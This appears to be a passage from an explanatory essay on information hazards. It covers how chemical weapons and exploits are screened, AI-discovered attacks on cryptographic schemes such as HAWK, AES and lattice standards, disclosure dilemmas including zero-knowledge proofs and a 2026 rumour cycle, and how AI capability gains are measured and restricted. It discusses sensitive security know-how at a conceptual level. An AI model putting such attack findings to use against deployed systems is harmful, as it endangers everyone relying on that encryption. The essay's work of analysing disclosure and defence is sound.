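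The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. An inspector can check whether a chemical is listed more easily than what someone intends to do with it, but member states may not list a chemical until after it has been used. They added the Novichok family of nerve agents in 2019, a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

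A buyer could also pay a company to make an unfamiliar molecule. Urbina and colleagues noted that hundreds of companies offer this service, with few if any checks against new and extremely toxic agents. These companies see the structure of the product, so they could screen it much as DNA suppliers screen sequences. They would have the same difficulty as those suppliers with unfamiliar designs, and the buyer could still go to another company or make the molecule without one. Preventing chemical weapons therefore depends more on checking the text.

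### Software exploits

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software, for instance to take control of a computer. If an AI system writes a working exploit, the reader can copy and run it within seconds, without going through a manufacturer or supplier.

The target computer is the only place every attack must pass through. Its owner can install a monitor that blocks listed actions, such as sending passwords to an unknown address, but every owner has to do this separately, and the list may not cover an attack that uses only ordinary operations. Repairing the flaw an attack uses works better because it stops every exploit that depends on that flaw, but millions of owners must each decide to install the repair. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners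 had not installed the fix.

A model's developer can reduce the risk from a newly found software flaw by telling the software's maker first and withholding the exploit until most users have had time to install the fix. The developer must therefore recognise that an answer contains an exploit before releasing it.

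## True results that weaken security: the cryptography cases of 2026

A flaw in an encryption method can endanger the users of every program that relies on it. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data private and proving who sent it, depends on calculations that are quick with the right key and impractically slow without it. A result that speeds up these calculations for people without the key is a capability insight, and it helps an attacker only if it is true.

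Cryptographers measure the work an attack takes in powers of two, so each increase of one in the exponent doubles the work. Nobody can carry out an attack that takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A new attack threatens people now if they use the scheme it targets and an attacker has enough computing power to carry it out at the key sizes those people have chosen. A machine can sometimes verify the number of steps, but it can't determine from the mathematics which schemes people use or how much computing power attackers have.

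### An attack anyone can run

A digital signature scheme lets a computer check who sent a message, for instance whether a website is the one it appears to be. A large enough quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines, could break most of the schemes now in use, but nobody has built one. HAWK, a proposed replacement, had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition for new signature standards.

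Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, found a much faster attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently. Several copies of Mythos worked together on this question. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The project took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on project management.

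For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If every step takes equally long, the older attack would have taken about 28,000 years on the same server.

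An attack this fast is easy to verify. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the discoverers can share the code and let anyone check that it recovers keys. The people checking don't need to follow the mathematics. But if websites had been using HAWK at this size, attackers could have used the same code against them.

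### An attack nobody can run

Mythos's other main result concerns AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten in the AES-128 version. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full version's safety margin. Mythos improved the best seven-round attack, which dated from 2013, by a factor of 200 to 800, mainly by removing a step in which the attacker had to try 256 possibilities. This project also cost about $100,000.

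The improved attack still takes about 2<sup>89</sup> operations, and it can begin only after the victim has encrypted 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choice. At a billion messages a second, collecting them would take about 1.3 quadrillion years, or roughly 90,000 times the age of the universe.

Nobody can run this attack, so people had to check it by reading it. Mythos found the main idea in days and refined the attack within about a week. Two researchers, who were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the subject first, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Green adds that the size of the improvement is uncertain, because it comes from an analysis on paper and some of the gain might disappear once somebody works out every detail.

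Anthropic found it much easier to verify an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, so the researchers could choose a random key and watch the program recover it. The attacks that are easiest to verify are therefore the ones that criminals could use soonest. A developer might reasonably treat a quick, successful test as a warning sign, but can't treat difficulty in verifying an attack as one.

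### Why Anthropic could publish

Neither result endangered a working system. HAWK was only a candidate, and the AES attack works only on a version with three fewer rounds than the real cipher. Green notes that the HAWK attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that is becoming a standard, because Falcon depends on a different problem.

A program could have checked some of this by looking up the scheme, the number of rounds and the key size in a register of what people use. But the register could easily omit ciphers that experts have neglected, and Anthropic warns that many ciphers protecting modern systems have received less scrutiny than they deserve. The right verdict also changes over time. If NIST had approved HAWK and browsers had adopted it, attackers could have learned from an identical paper a few years later that a system in use had about half the strength its users expected.

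People made the decision. Anthropic consulted academics, shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners, and sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. It published on July 28 and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later, though they had already known about the attack for weeks.

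HAWK's designers could have repaired the scheme by doubling the size of its keys, but larger keys would have removed much of the efficiency that was its main attraction. The theorem established how much strength HAWK had lost, and the designers had to judge whether the remaining strength was worth having.

Withholding the attack would probably not have kept the weakness secret for long. PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK with a different mathematical approach. Green was not surprised by the ingredients of Anthropic's attack, because Mythos had mostly applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before. If the attack had been withheld, NIST could also have approved a weak scheme.

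The decision would be harder if a model broke cryptography that is in use. Anthropic raised that possibility in July and said governments, academics and industry would have to work out an answer together.

### Faster only at enormous sizes

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One describes a new quantum attack on the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST issued in 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme. Both are supposed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, usually in combination with an older method.

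The new attack is asymptotically faster than earlier ones, which means that it takes fewer steps once the keys are large enough. "Large enough" can be far beyond any size in use. Suppose an old method takes 2<sup>n/4</sup> steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power 5(log<sub>2</sub> *n*)<sup>2</sup>. (Both formulas are invented.)

| Size *n* | Steps with the old method | Steps with the new method |
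|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>500</sup> |
| 2,048 | 2<sup>512</sup> | 2<sup>605</sup> |
| 4,096 | 2<sup>1,024</sup> | 2<sup>720</sup> |
| 1,048,576 | 2<sup>262,144</sup> | 2<sup>2,000</sup> |

The new method becomes faster than the old one somewhere between sizes 2,048 and 4,096, and at a million it is far faster. A mathematician could therefore truthfully announce an enormous speed-up even though the method posed no new risk to a bank with keys of size 1,024.

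The bank might still have a problem later, because engineers usually respond to a stronger attack by making keys bigger. In the table, going from 2,048 to 4,096 doubles the exponent for the old method but adds only 115 to the exponent for the new one, so bigger keys add much less protection than before. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* describes a similar finding about the real standards. If engineers scaled them up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

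This assessment came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers from institutions including MIT and Stanford. The panel estimated that the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations even against the lowest security levels of the two standards. 2<sup>1000</sup> has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still impractical. The panel also found that the papers contained no new way to break widely used lattice schemes with ordinary computers.

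The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but left open whether they could ever improve it enough to break the standards. That depends largely on the kind of improvement. If each improvement cut the required computation by a factor of ten, researchers would need about 270 of them to get from 2<sup>1000</sup> to 2<sup>100</sup>. But a good idea can shrink the exponent itself, as the attack on HAWK did. Halving the exponent three times would reduce 2<sup>1000</sup> to 2<sup>125</sup>. Nobody has shown whether even one halving is possible here.

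Experts can therefore accept the same theorem and differ on how dangerous it is. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that the findings were no reason to panic about systems such as banking, and praised Anthropic for testing the schemes. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin was more worried that, with AI advancing so quickly in mathematics, somebody would eventually turn the theoretical weakness into a practical one.

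Anthropic's view changed a little. It still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key schemes available, but it has less long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make those schemes efficient. The other three papers increased its confidence in lattices without those patterns. Because of this uncertainty, the review group recommended that organisations combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that a single discovery cannot expose everything.

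### What the proof checker settled

Anthropic also published its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Someone writes the claim as a formal statement with exact definitions, then writes a proof that the computer can check. Lean confirmed the proofs of the formal statements in the November papers.

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the English text of a paper. According to Martin, Anthropic says that only AI models had made that comparison when it released the papers. A mismatch can be easy to overlook. Suppose a paper claims that an algorithm finishes within a million steps. The formal version has to define a step, and if the definition accidentally lets one step do an unlimited amount of work, the formal statement may be true and easy to prove even though the paper's claim is false. Lean would correctly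 confirm the proof. This is why, according to Green on Cryptography Engineering, experts often still have to check how the theorem is stated.

Even so, the check saved a lot of time. On July 31 Daniel Simon, known for his early work on quantum computing, released a draft describing a quantum algorithm that would have had serious consequences for lattice cryptography. According to the security company Keyfactor, other researchers took about two weeks to show that his argument could not lead to an efficient solution, and in the meantime people who relied on lattice cryptography had to worry about it.

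Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Aaronson now assumes a proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, because the companies supply Lean certificates. Reviewers who can make the same assumption can spend their time on the resources an attack requires and how it might be improved.

In principle, some of those questions also have mathematical answers. A proof that no efficient attack on ML-KEM exists would end the worry about improved attacks. But it would also settle P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Until someone finds such a proof, judging the standards safe partly means forecasting what other people and other models will discover.

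### Two weeks of rumours

The review group reached its judgement before most people knew what it was judging. On November 15, the night before about 20 cryptographers met for a workshop at MIT, an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page paper in their chat channel and asked them to share it only with close collaborators. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* reports that they dropped everything to analyse it overnight. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* dates the private sharing to November 16. Over the following two weeks, word got out in fragments:

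- **November 24:** Aaronson wrote that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break the widely used RSA system. He later added that what he considered almost certain fell far short of this.
- **November 25:** He wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies had results that would break some encryption now in use, but that he didn't know what they were.
- **November 27:** He said he had specific information that a major theoretical result was coming, and that it would not put deployed systems in imminent danger.
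- **November 29:** Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked to the review group's new website. This set off more speculation, although he explained that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement.
- **November 30:** Anthropic published the papers in the evening, and the review group released its assessment.

By then many people believed that somebody had broken RSA, and company boards were asking whether their organisations were safe. Two members of Congress requested a classified briefing hours before the release, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

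The applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had obtained a copy of the paper, and on November 30 he tried to calm people down. He said that the result was very significant, that it did not concern RSA and that he did not believe it affected Bitcoin or Ethereum as they work today. He also shared a hash of the paper's title, which is a short string computed from the text. Nobody can feasibly recover a text from a good hash, but anyone can guess the text and check whether its hash matches. The security researcher Michael Debono posted a title about quantum algorithms for lattices, and The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) confirmed that the title's hash matched the one Kobeissi had shared.

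The hash let people check guesses at the title mechanically, though it had seemed to reveal nothing. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing it would have prevented this, because a guesser would have had to guess the string too.

After the release, Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people, The Block reports. Ciaran Martin, Britain's former cybersecurity chief, called the handling a circus and blamed both governments and AI companies for not answering the rumours, according to Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken*.

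Their criticism seems fair, because a statement on November 25 that RSA was unaffected would have given an attacker very little help. Anthropic did have good reason to let experts examine the paper before the public saw it, and doing so meant the experts' verdict was ready on the day of publication.

Regularly making such statements has drawbacks, though. Green lists four main sources of hard problems for public-key cryptography: factoring, elliptic curves, lattices and error-correcting codes. Kobeissi's reassurances about RSA, Bitcoin and Ethereum suggested that the subject was not one of the first two, so even without the title, a reader could have narrowed it to lattices or codes. And if a company always denies false alarms, people will take its silence about the next rumour as confirmation. It could avoid this by never commenting on rumours, but then it could not have calmed anyone in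 November.

### A proof that hides the discovery

Google had tried to reveal less in March 2026, when its human researchers found a result about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography, but they keep revising their estimates of how large it must be. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) put the requirement at fewer than 500,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for a few minutes. That was about one twentieth of the earlier figure, but no such machine exists yet.

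Much of the saving came from a better design for one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found it, had published similar improvements before without trouble. Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that this time people questioned whether publishing was wise. A capable quantum computer might arrive within a few years, before some companies had replaced their encryption, and the design might then help attackers more than defenders. The usual practice of warning a software maker and waiting for a fix looked inadequate for a problem affecting so many systems.

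Google still wanted to publish the estimate, because defenders need it to decide how quickly to act. It also wanted to provide evidence, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, and an unsupported claim that someone can break it could do damage even if false. The team therefore withheld the design and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why.

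A standard illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. You want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ, without revealing which is which. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they changed places. You can always answer correctly. Someone who saw no difference would have to guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, your friend is nearly certain that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

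Google's version proves that a program ran correctly on a secret input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. The proof shows that the total is 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's secret input was the design. The program tested it on 9,024 random cases, counted the qubits and operations the design used, and published upper limits for both.

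A design that gave wrong results in 1% of cases would have about a 4 in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of passing 9,024 random tests. One that failed in 1 in 10,000 cases would pass about 41% of the time, but the attack can tolerate such rare errors. Anyone could therefore use a computer to check that the design worked and what resources it required. The decision to hide it was based on people's expectations about quantum computers and how soon companies would replace their encryption.

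Security researchers at Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's code, since fixed, to produce a false proof that passed the check. The bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move the need for trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. The researchers could find the bugs only because Google had published the checking program, so anyone who withholds a discovery in this way has a good reason to publish as much of the checking code as possible.

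### Found again in two months

About two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published designs that performed about as well. PostQuantum's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) compares them with Google's. The figures are for one addition of points on the curve that Bitcoin uses, and they count error-corrected qubits, each of which would consist of hundreds of physical qubits.

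| Design | Qubits | Expensive operations |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest operations | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest operations | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's designs need about 1.5% more qubits and roughly 10% fewer operations than Google's. The details differ, but the key ideas are the same, and Google had published them itself. The most demanding part of adding two points is a multiplication, and an earlier paper from Gidney's team on a different quantum algorithm had explained how to do it in less space. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could combine the papers and did not expect the secret to last the year. To keep it longer, Google would also have had to withhold research that looked harmless and had other uses.

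Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and now thinks researchers should simply publish such results. He gives three reasons:

- Announcing a secret solution attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by 100.
- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find one. The mathematician George Dantzig once solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
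- The announcement identifies the people who know the secret, so a violent government or gang would know whom to threaten.

His first two reasons can reinforce each other. Suppose a researcher has a year to spend and thinks there is a 5% chance that a much cheaper attack exists. She will probably work on something else. The zero-knowledge proof raises the chance to nearly 100% and makes the search about 20 times as promising. Now suppose that each person who tries has a 1% chance of success in a given month. With two people trying, the chance that at least one succeeds that month is about 2%. With 200, it is about 87%. (These figures are invented, apart from Gidney's factor of 100.)

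This is an unusually pure case of Bostrom's idea hazard, because the proof guarantees that readers learn only that the design exists and what resources it requires.

AI systems may respond to this kind of information too. When Anthropic's researcher first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, it made little effort because it thought further progress on such a thoroughly studied cipher was impossible. The researcher wrote that the models tended not to try for this reason and needed a lot of prompting. Claude then reorganised its search around new ideas and began to find some. This is one anecdote, and the researcher offered encouragement rather than evidence. But a published proof that an improvement exists would be a much better reason to keep looking. Anyone with a similar model and $100,000 could afford a search on the scale of Anthropic's.

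The two months are weaker evidence against secrecy than they seem. Schrottenloher was already a leading specialist who had recently helped set a record for the fewest qubits in this kind of attack, so he might have found the designs without Google's announcement. The crucial technique had also been published already. A result that needed an entirely new idea could stay hidden much longer.

But defenders need far longer than two months. Google aims to finish replacing its vulnerable encryption in 2029. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. Someone can also record encrypted messages today and keep them until a computer exists that can decrypt them, and replacing the encryption later won't protect those messages.

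Trail of Bits recommends releasing the details about 30 days after a fix becomes available, which is the ordinary practice for software flaws. That works when users can install a fix within a month. Replacements for elliptic-curve schemes already exist, but installing them everywhere will take years, and researchers who wait that long have to assume nobody else will find the attack first. Gidney's case for openness is therefore strong for this result, since attackers can't use the designs without a machine that nobody has. If such machines existed, publishing the designs would help attackers immediately.

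### Warnings about unpublished results

The companies apparently had more worrying results than the November papers. On December 2 the National Security Agency, the US government's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory. Federal agencies and leading technology and AI companies also published joint statements urging everyone to move to encryption that resists quantum computers. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that separate, unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings.

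The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. People looking for the unpublished weakness may take this as a clue, rightly or wrongly. It would be hard to warn defenders usefully without creating such clues, because defenders need to know which scheme to replace and attackers can read the same announcement.

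## Findings that make AI systems more capable

A capability insight about AI has no particular target, unlike a new attack on encryption, which threatens the people who use the scheme it breaks. The insight may be a change to a model's architecture (the way its parts fit together), training data or training procedure that makes a stronger system affordable. Anything that system can do, good or bad, then becomes possible sooner. A guard meant to stop the most important of these findings would have to estimate how valuable each one is.

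### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual unit is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which computing power would have to rise to get the same improvement without the finding. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it for improvements that developers add after a model's main training:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*, without the new method.
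2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same *C*, with the method.
3. Estimate the amount *C′* that a model without the method would need to match the second result.

The gain is *C′*/*C*. Davidson and colleagues calculate it at the scale the method's inventors used, which gives one number per method. One number is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of scale, *f*(*C*). If the old method uses an amount of computing *C*, the new one gets the same performance with *C*/*f*(*C*).

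### A small test that gives the wrong verdict

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. Some loss is unavoidable, and the rest tends to fall as a power of the computing used. Suppose the avoidable loss is *aC*<sup>−α</sup> with the old method and *bC*<sup>−β</sup> with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$aC^{-\alpha} = b\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-\beta}, \quad\text{so}\quad f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

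If the exponents are equal, the gain is constant. If the new method's exponent is even slightly larger, the gain grows with scale. In this invented example, α is 0.0878, β is 0.1, and the new method saves 5% in a small test:

| Operations with the old method | Gain | Computing saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> (small test) | 1.05 | 5% |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.8 | 46% |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 3.2 | 69% |
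| 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.7 | 82% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> (full scale) | 10 | 90% |

A guard that blocks findings that save more than half the computing would let this one through after the small test, and even after a test 100 times larger. The small test might not detect the saving, because a 5% saving lowers the avoidable loss by only about half a percent, and two runs of the same experiment can easily differ by that much.

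Testing at several sizes would show that the gain is growing, but somebody still has to extrapolate to full scale. If the estimate of the growth exponent (0.122 here) is off by a quarter in either direction, the predicted gain at full scale could range from about 6 to 17. Extrapolation can also overestimate the gain, since a large early gain may shrink with scale. An asymptotic result, such as the new exponent for matrix multiplication that Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) describes, may bring no saving at the sizes people use.

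### How much past gains depended on scale

An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), looked for this effect by fitting formulas to data on past language models. The fits suggested that changes in the exponents had contributed almost nothing. The paper estimated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

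Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations. Together, the changes they tested gave only a 7.9-fold gain, and adding published estimates for the other innovations left the total below 100-fold.

They then compared two architectures at a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one word at a time, and the transformer, from 2017, is the basis of modern language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Most later refinements to the transformer gave about the same gain at every size.

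Switching to the transformer gives a 352-fold gain when extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023. A better rule for dividing computing between larger models and more training text multiplies this by 3.7, and the remaining changes bring the total to about 3,360. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically.

The figure of 3,360 is uncertain, because no model in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the figure a lot. The growth from 7.9 to 29 is better evidence, since the researchers measured it directly. A reviewer who saw only a small test would have greatly underestimated the transformer.

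*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with an extreme model, in which a system's capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 if *T* is 10, but raises it from 100,000 to a million if *T* is 1,000. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up at the time. If so, the pattern could change when computing becomes scarce.

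The uplift from a scale-dependent finding goes mostly to readers with enormous data centres, so a guard would need information about the reader as well as the method. It would also need a baseline for measuring the gain. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of growing transformers that use "mixture of experts", a technique that runs only part of the model on each word. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. A rule against "any finding worth more than a factor of three" would forbid or allow the same models depending on the baseline.

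### Improvements that AI has found

In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write programs and automatic tests to select the best ones. It sped up an important part of the code for training Gemini, Google's main model, by 23%. Because that code accounted for about a twentieth of the work, total training time fell by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of another widely used component by up to 32.5%. Gains like these are easy to measure because the new code does the same calculation faster.

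A common way to improve a model's accuracy on mathematics problems is to generate 64 answers and choose the most frequent. In a 2026 project called AutoTTS, Anthropic's coding agent wrote a rule for when to start, continue or abandon an attempt. According to The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, this rule matched the accuracy of the 64-answer method with about 70% fewer tokens, and the search for it cost $39.90. The improvement over the best methods people had already designed was smaller.

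Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data and interview its staff. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The speedup could come from hundreds of small findings, each too small for a guard to block.

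### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can decide which AI experiments to run. On eight research tasks, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

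Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means roughly that it reached the same score with less than half the computing. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results still doubles about every 14.6 months. The recent models have mainly become faster at reaching results that experts could also reach.

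Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most adjusted or combined published methods. None of the models' or humans' submissions contained a component new to the literature, so this is weak evidence that people are more inventive. The models could see their scores as they worked. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

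All the tasks ran on a single processor, so they favor methods that improve results at small scale. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. This is good practice, but a researcher who followed it would probably discard the method in the table above.

One of the experiments gave models a task close to what a guard would have to do, which was to predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and if the trend continues, they would close 90% of it around October 2030. A guard's job is harder because it has to predict results at a scale where nobody has yet run the experiment.

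### Is a cheaper method a harm?

Even a perfect prediction of how much a finding would improve AI capabilities would not settle whether to block it. Davidson argues in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* that a period of accelerated AI progress could significantly worsen the risks of misuse, concentrated power and loss of control. On this view, a finding that makes AI more capable does harm by leaving less time for safety work.

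Others see most such findings as ordinary progress. In February 2025, when a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused alarm, Amodei said in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that the model contained important innovations but was on the usual curve. On that curve, costs fall about fourfold a year, so a finding that cuts costs by a factor of *g* is worth log *g* / log 4 years of normal progress. A 1% gain, about the size of AlphaEvolve's, is worth less than three days, and a factor of ten is worth about 20 months. The 20-month figure overstates the effect if a rival would have made the same discovery three months later.

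But a finding can be on the usual curve and still be harmful, because the curve is made up of such findings. Somebody who thinks the normal pace is too fast will want fewer of them. By November 2026 Amodei was himself calling for a slower pace, although he still thought a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If he is right, whether a finding is beneficial or dangerous could depend on which country has it.

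Cheaper training also helps safety researchers, who can build and study more models. They may benefit less than capabilities researchers, because much of their work is harder to score automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. These figures measure agreement with people rather than results, so we can't compare them directly with TasteVal's.

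### Rules that avoid judging the text

In November 2018 MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep them internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had seen, at a time when AI researchers routinely posted their papers online.

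According to MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), its work on understanding AI might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't speed up calculations, in which case MIRI should share it widely. The work might instead resemble probability theory, which can't classify a photograph by itself but helped people discover the methods that can. MIRI thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight it had. Its researchers also said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

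The default withholds findings without anyone having to assess them, which makes it safe and easy to apply. People judge only the findings that somebody proposes to release. MIRI acknowledged that the default would make collaboration with outside researchers harder. A small nonprofit can accept that drawback, but a company that sells answers could not.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes the opposite default for safety research, under which researchers publish unless a committee approves a restriction. The committee includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. It must put five things in writing:

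- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how large the harm is
- whether measures such as removing details would reduce it
- which of four levels of disclosure applies, from full publication to delayed release
- when to reconsider

A program could check that the form is complete, and Navaie would refuse the restriction if any item were missing. But the committee has to judge the finding itself, and the second item depends on the kind of estimate that a small test can get badly wrong. The date for reconsidering helps, because somebody may have tried the method at a larger scale by then. Anyone can appeal, and at least half the members of the committee that hears the appeal must be new. A public log records each restriction and the members who signed it. This makes the decision accountable, but outsiders can also learn from the log that there is something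 to find and who knows it, as Gidney warned about Google's secret circuits.

Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei wants a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Anthropic's rule controls who uses the new model and when, without judging individual findings, so it works equally well on findings that no reviewer would recognise as important.

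Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old model makes them twice as productive as they would be without AI, and the new one three times as productive. During a 14-day wait they do 28 days' worth of unaided work instead of 42, and with the new model they can make up the difference in under five days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 30 days.

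Someone also has to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which is exempt. An experiment may be both, for instance if it makes a model follow instructions more reliably. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes this distinction itself. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check how it does this, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

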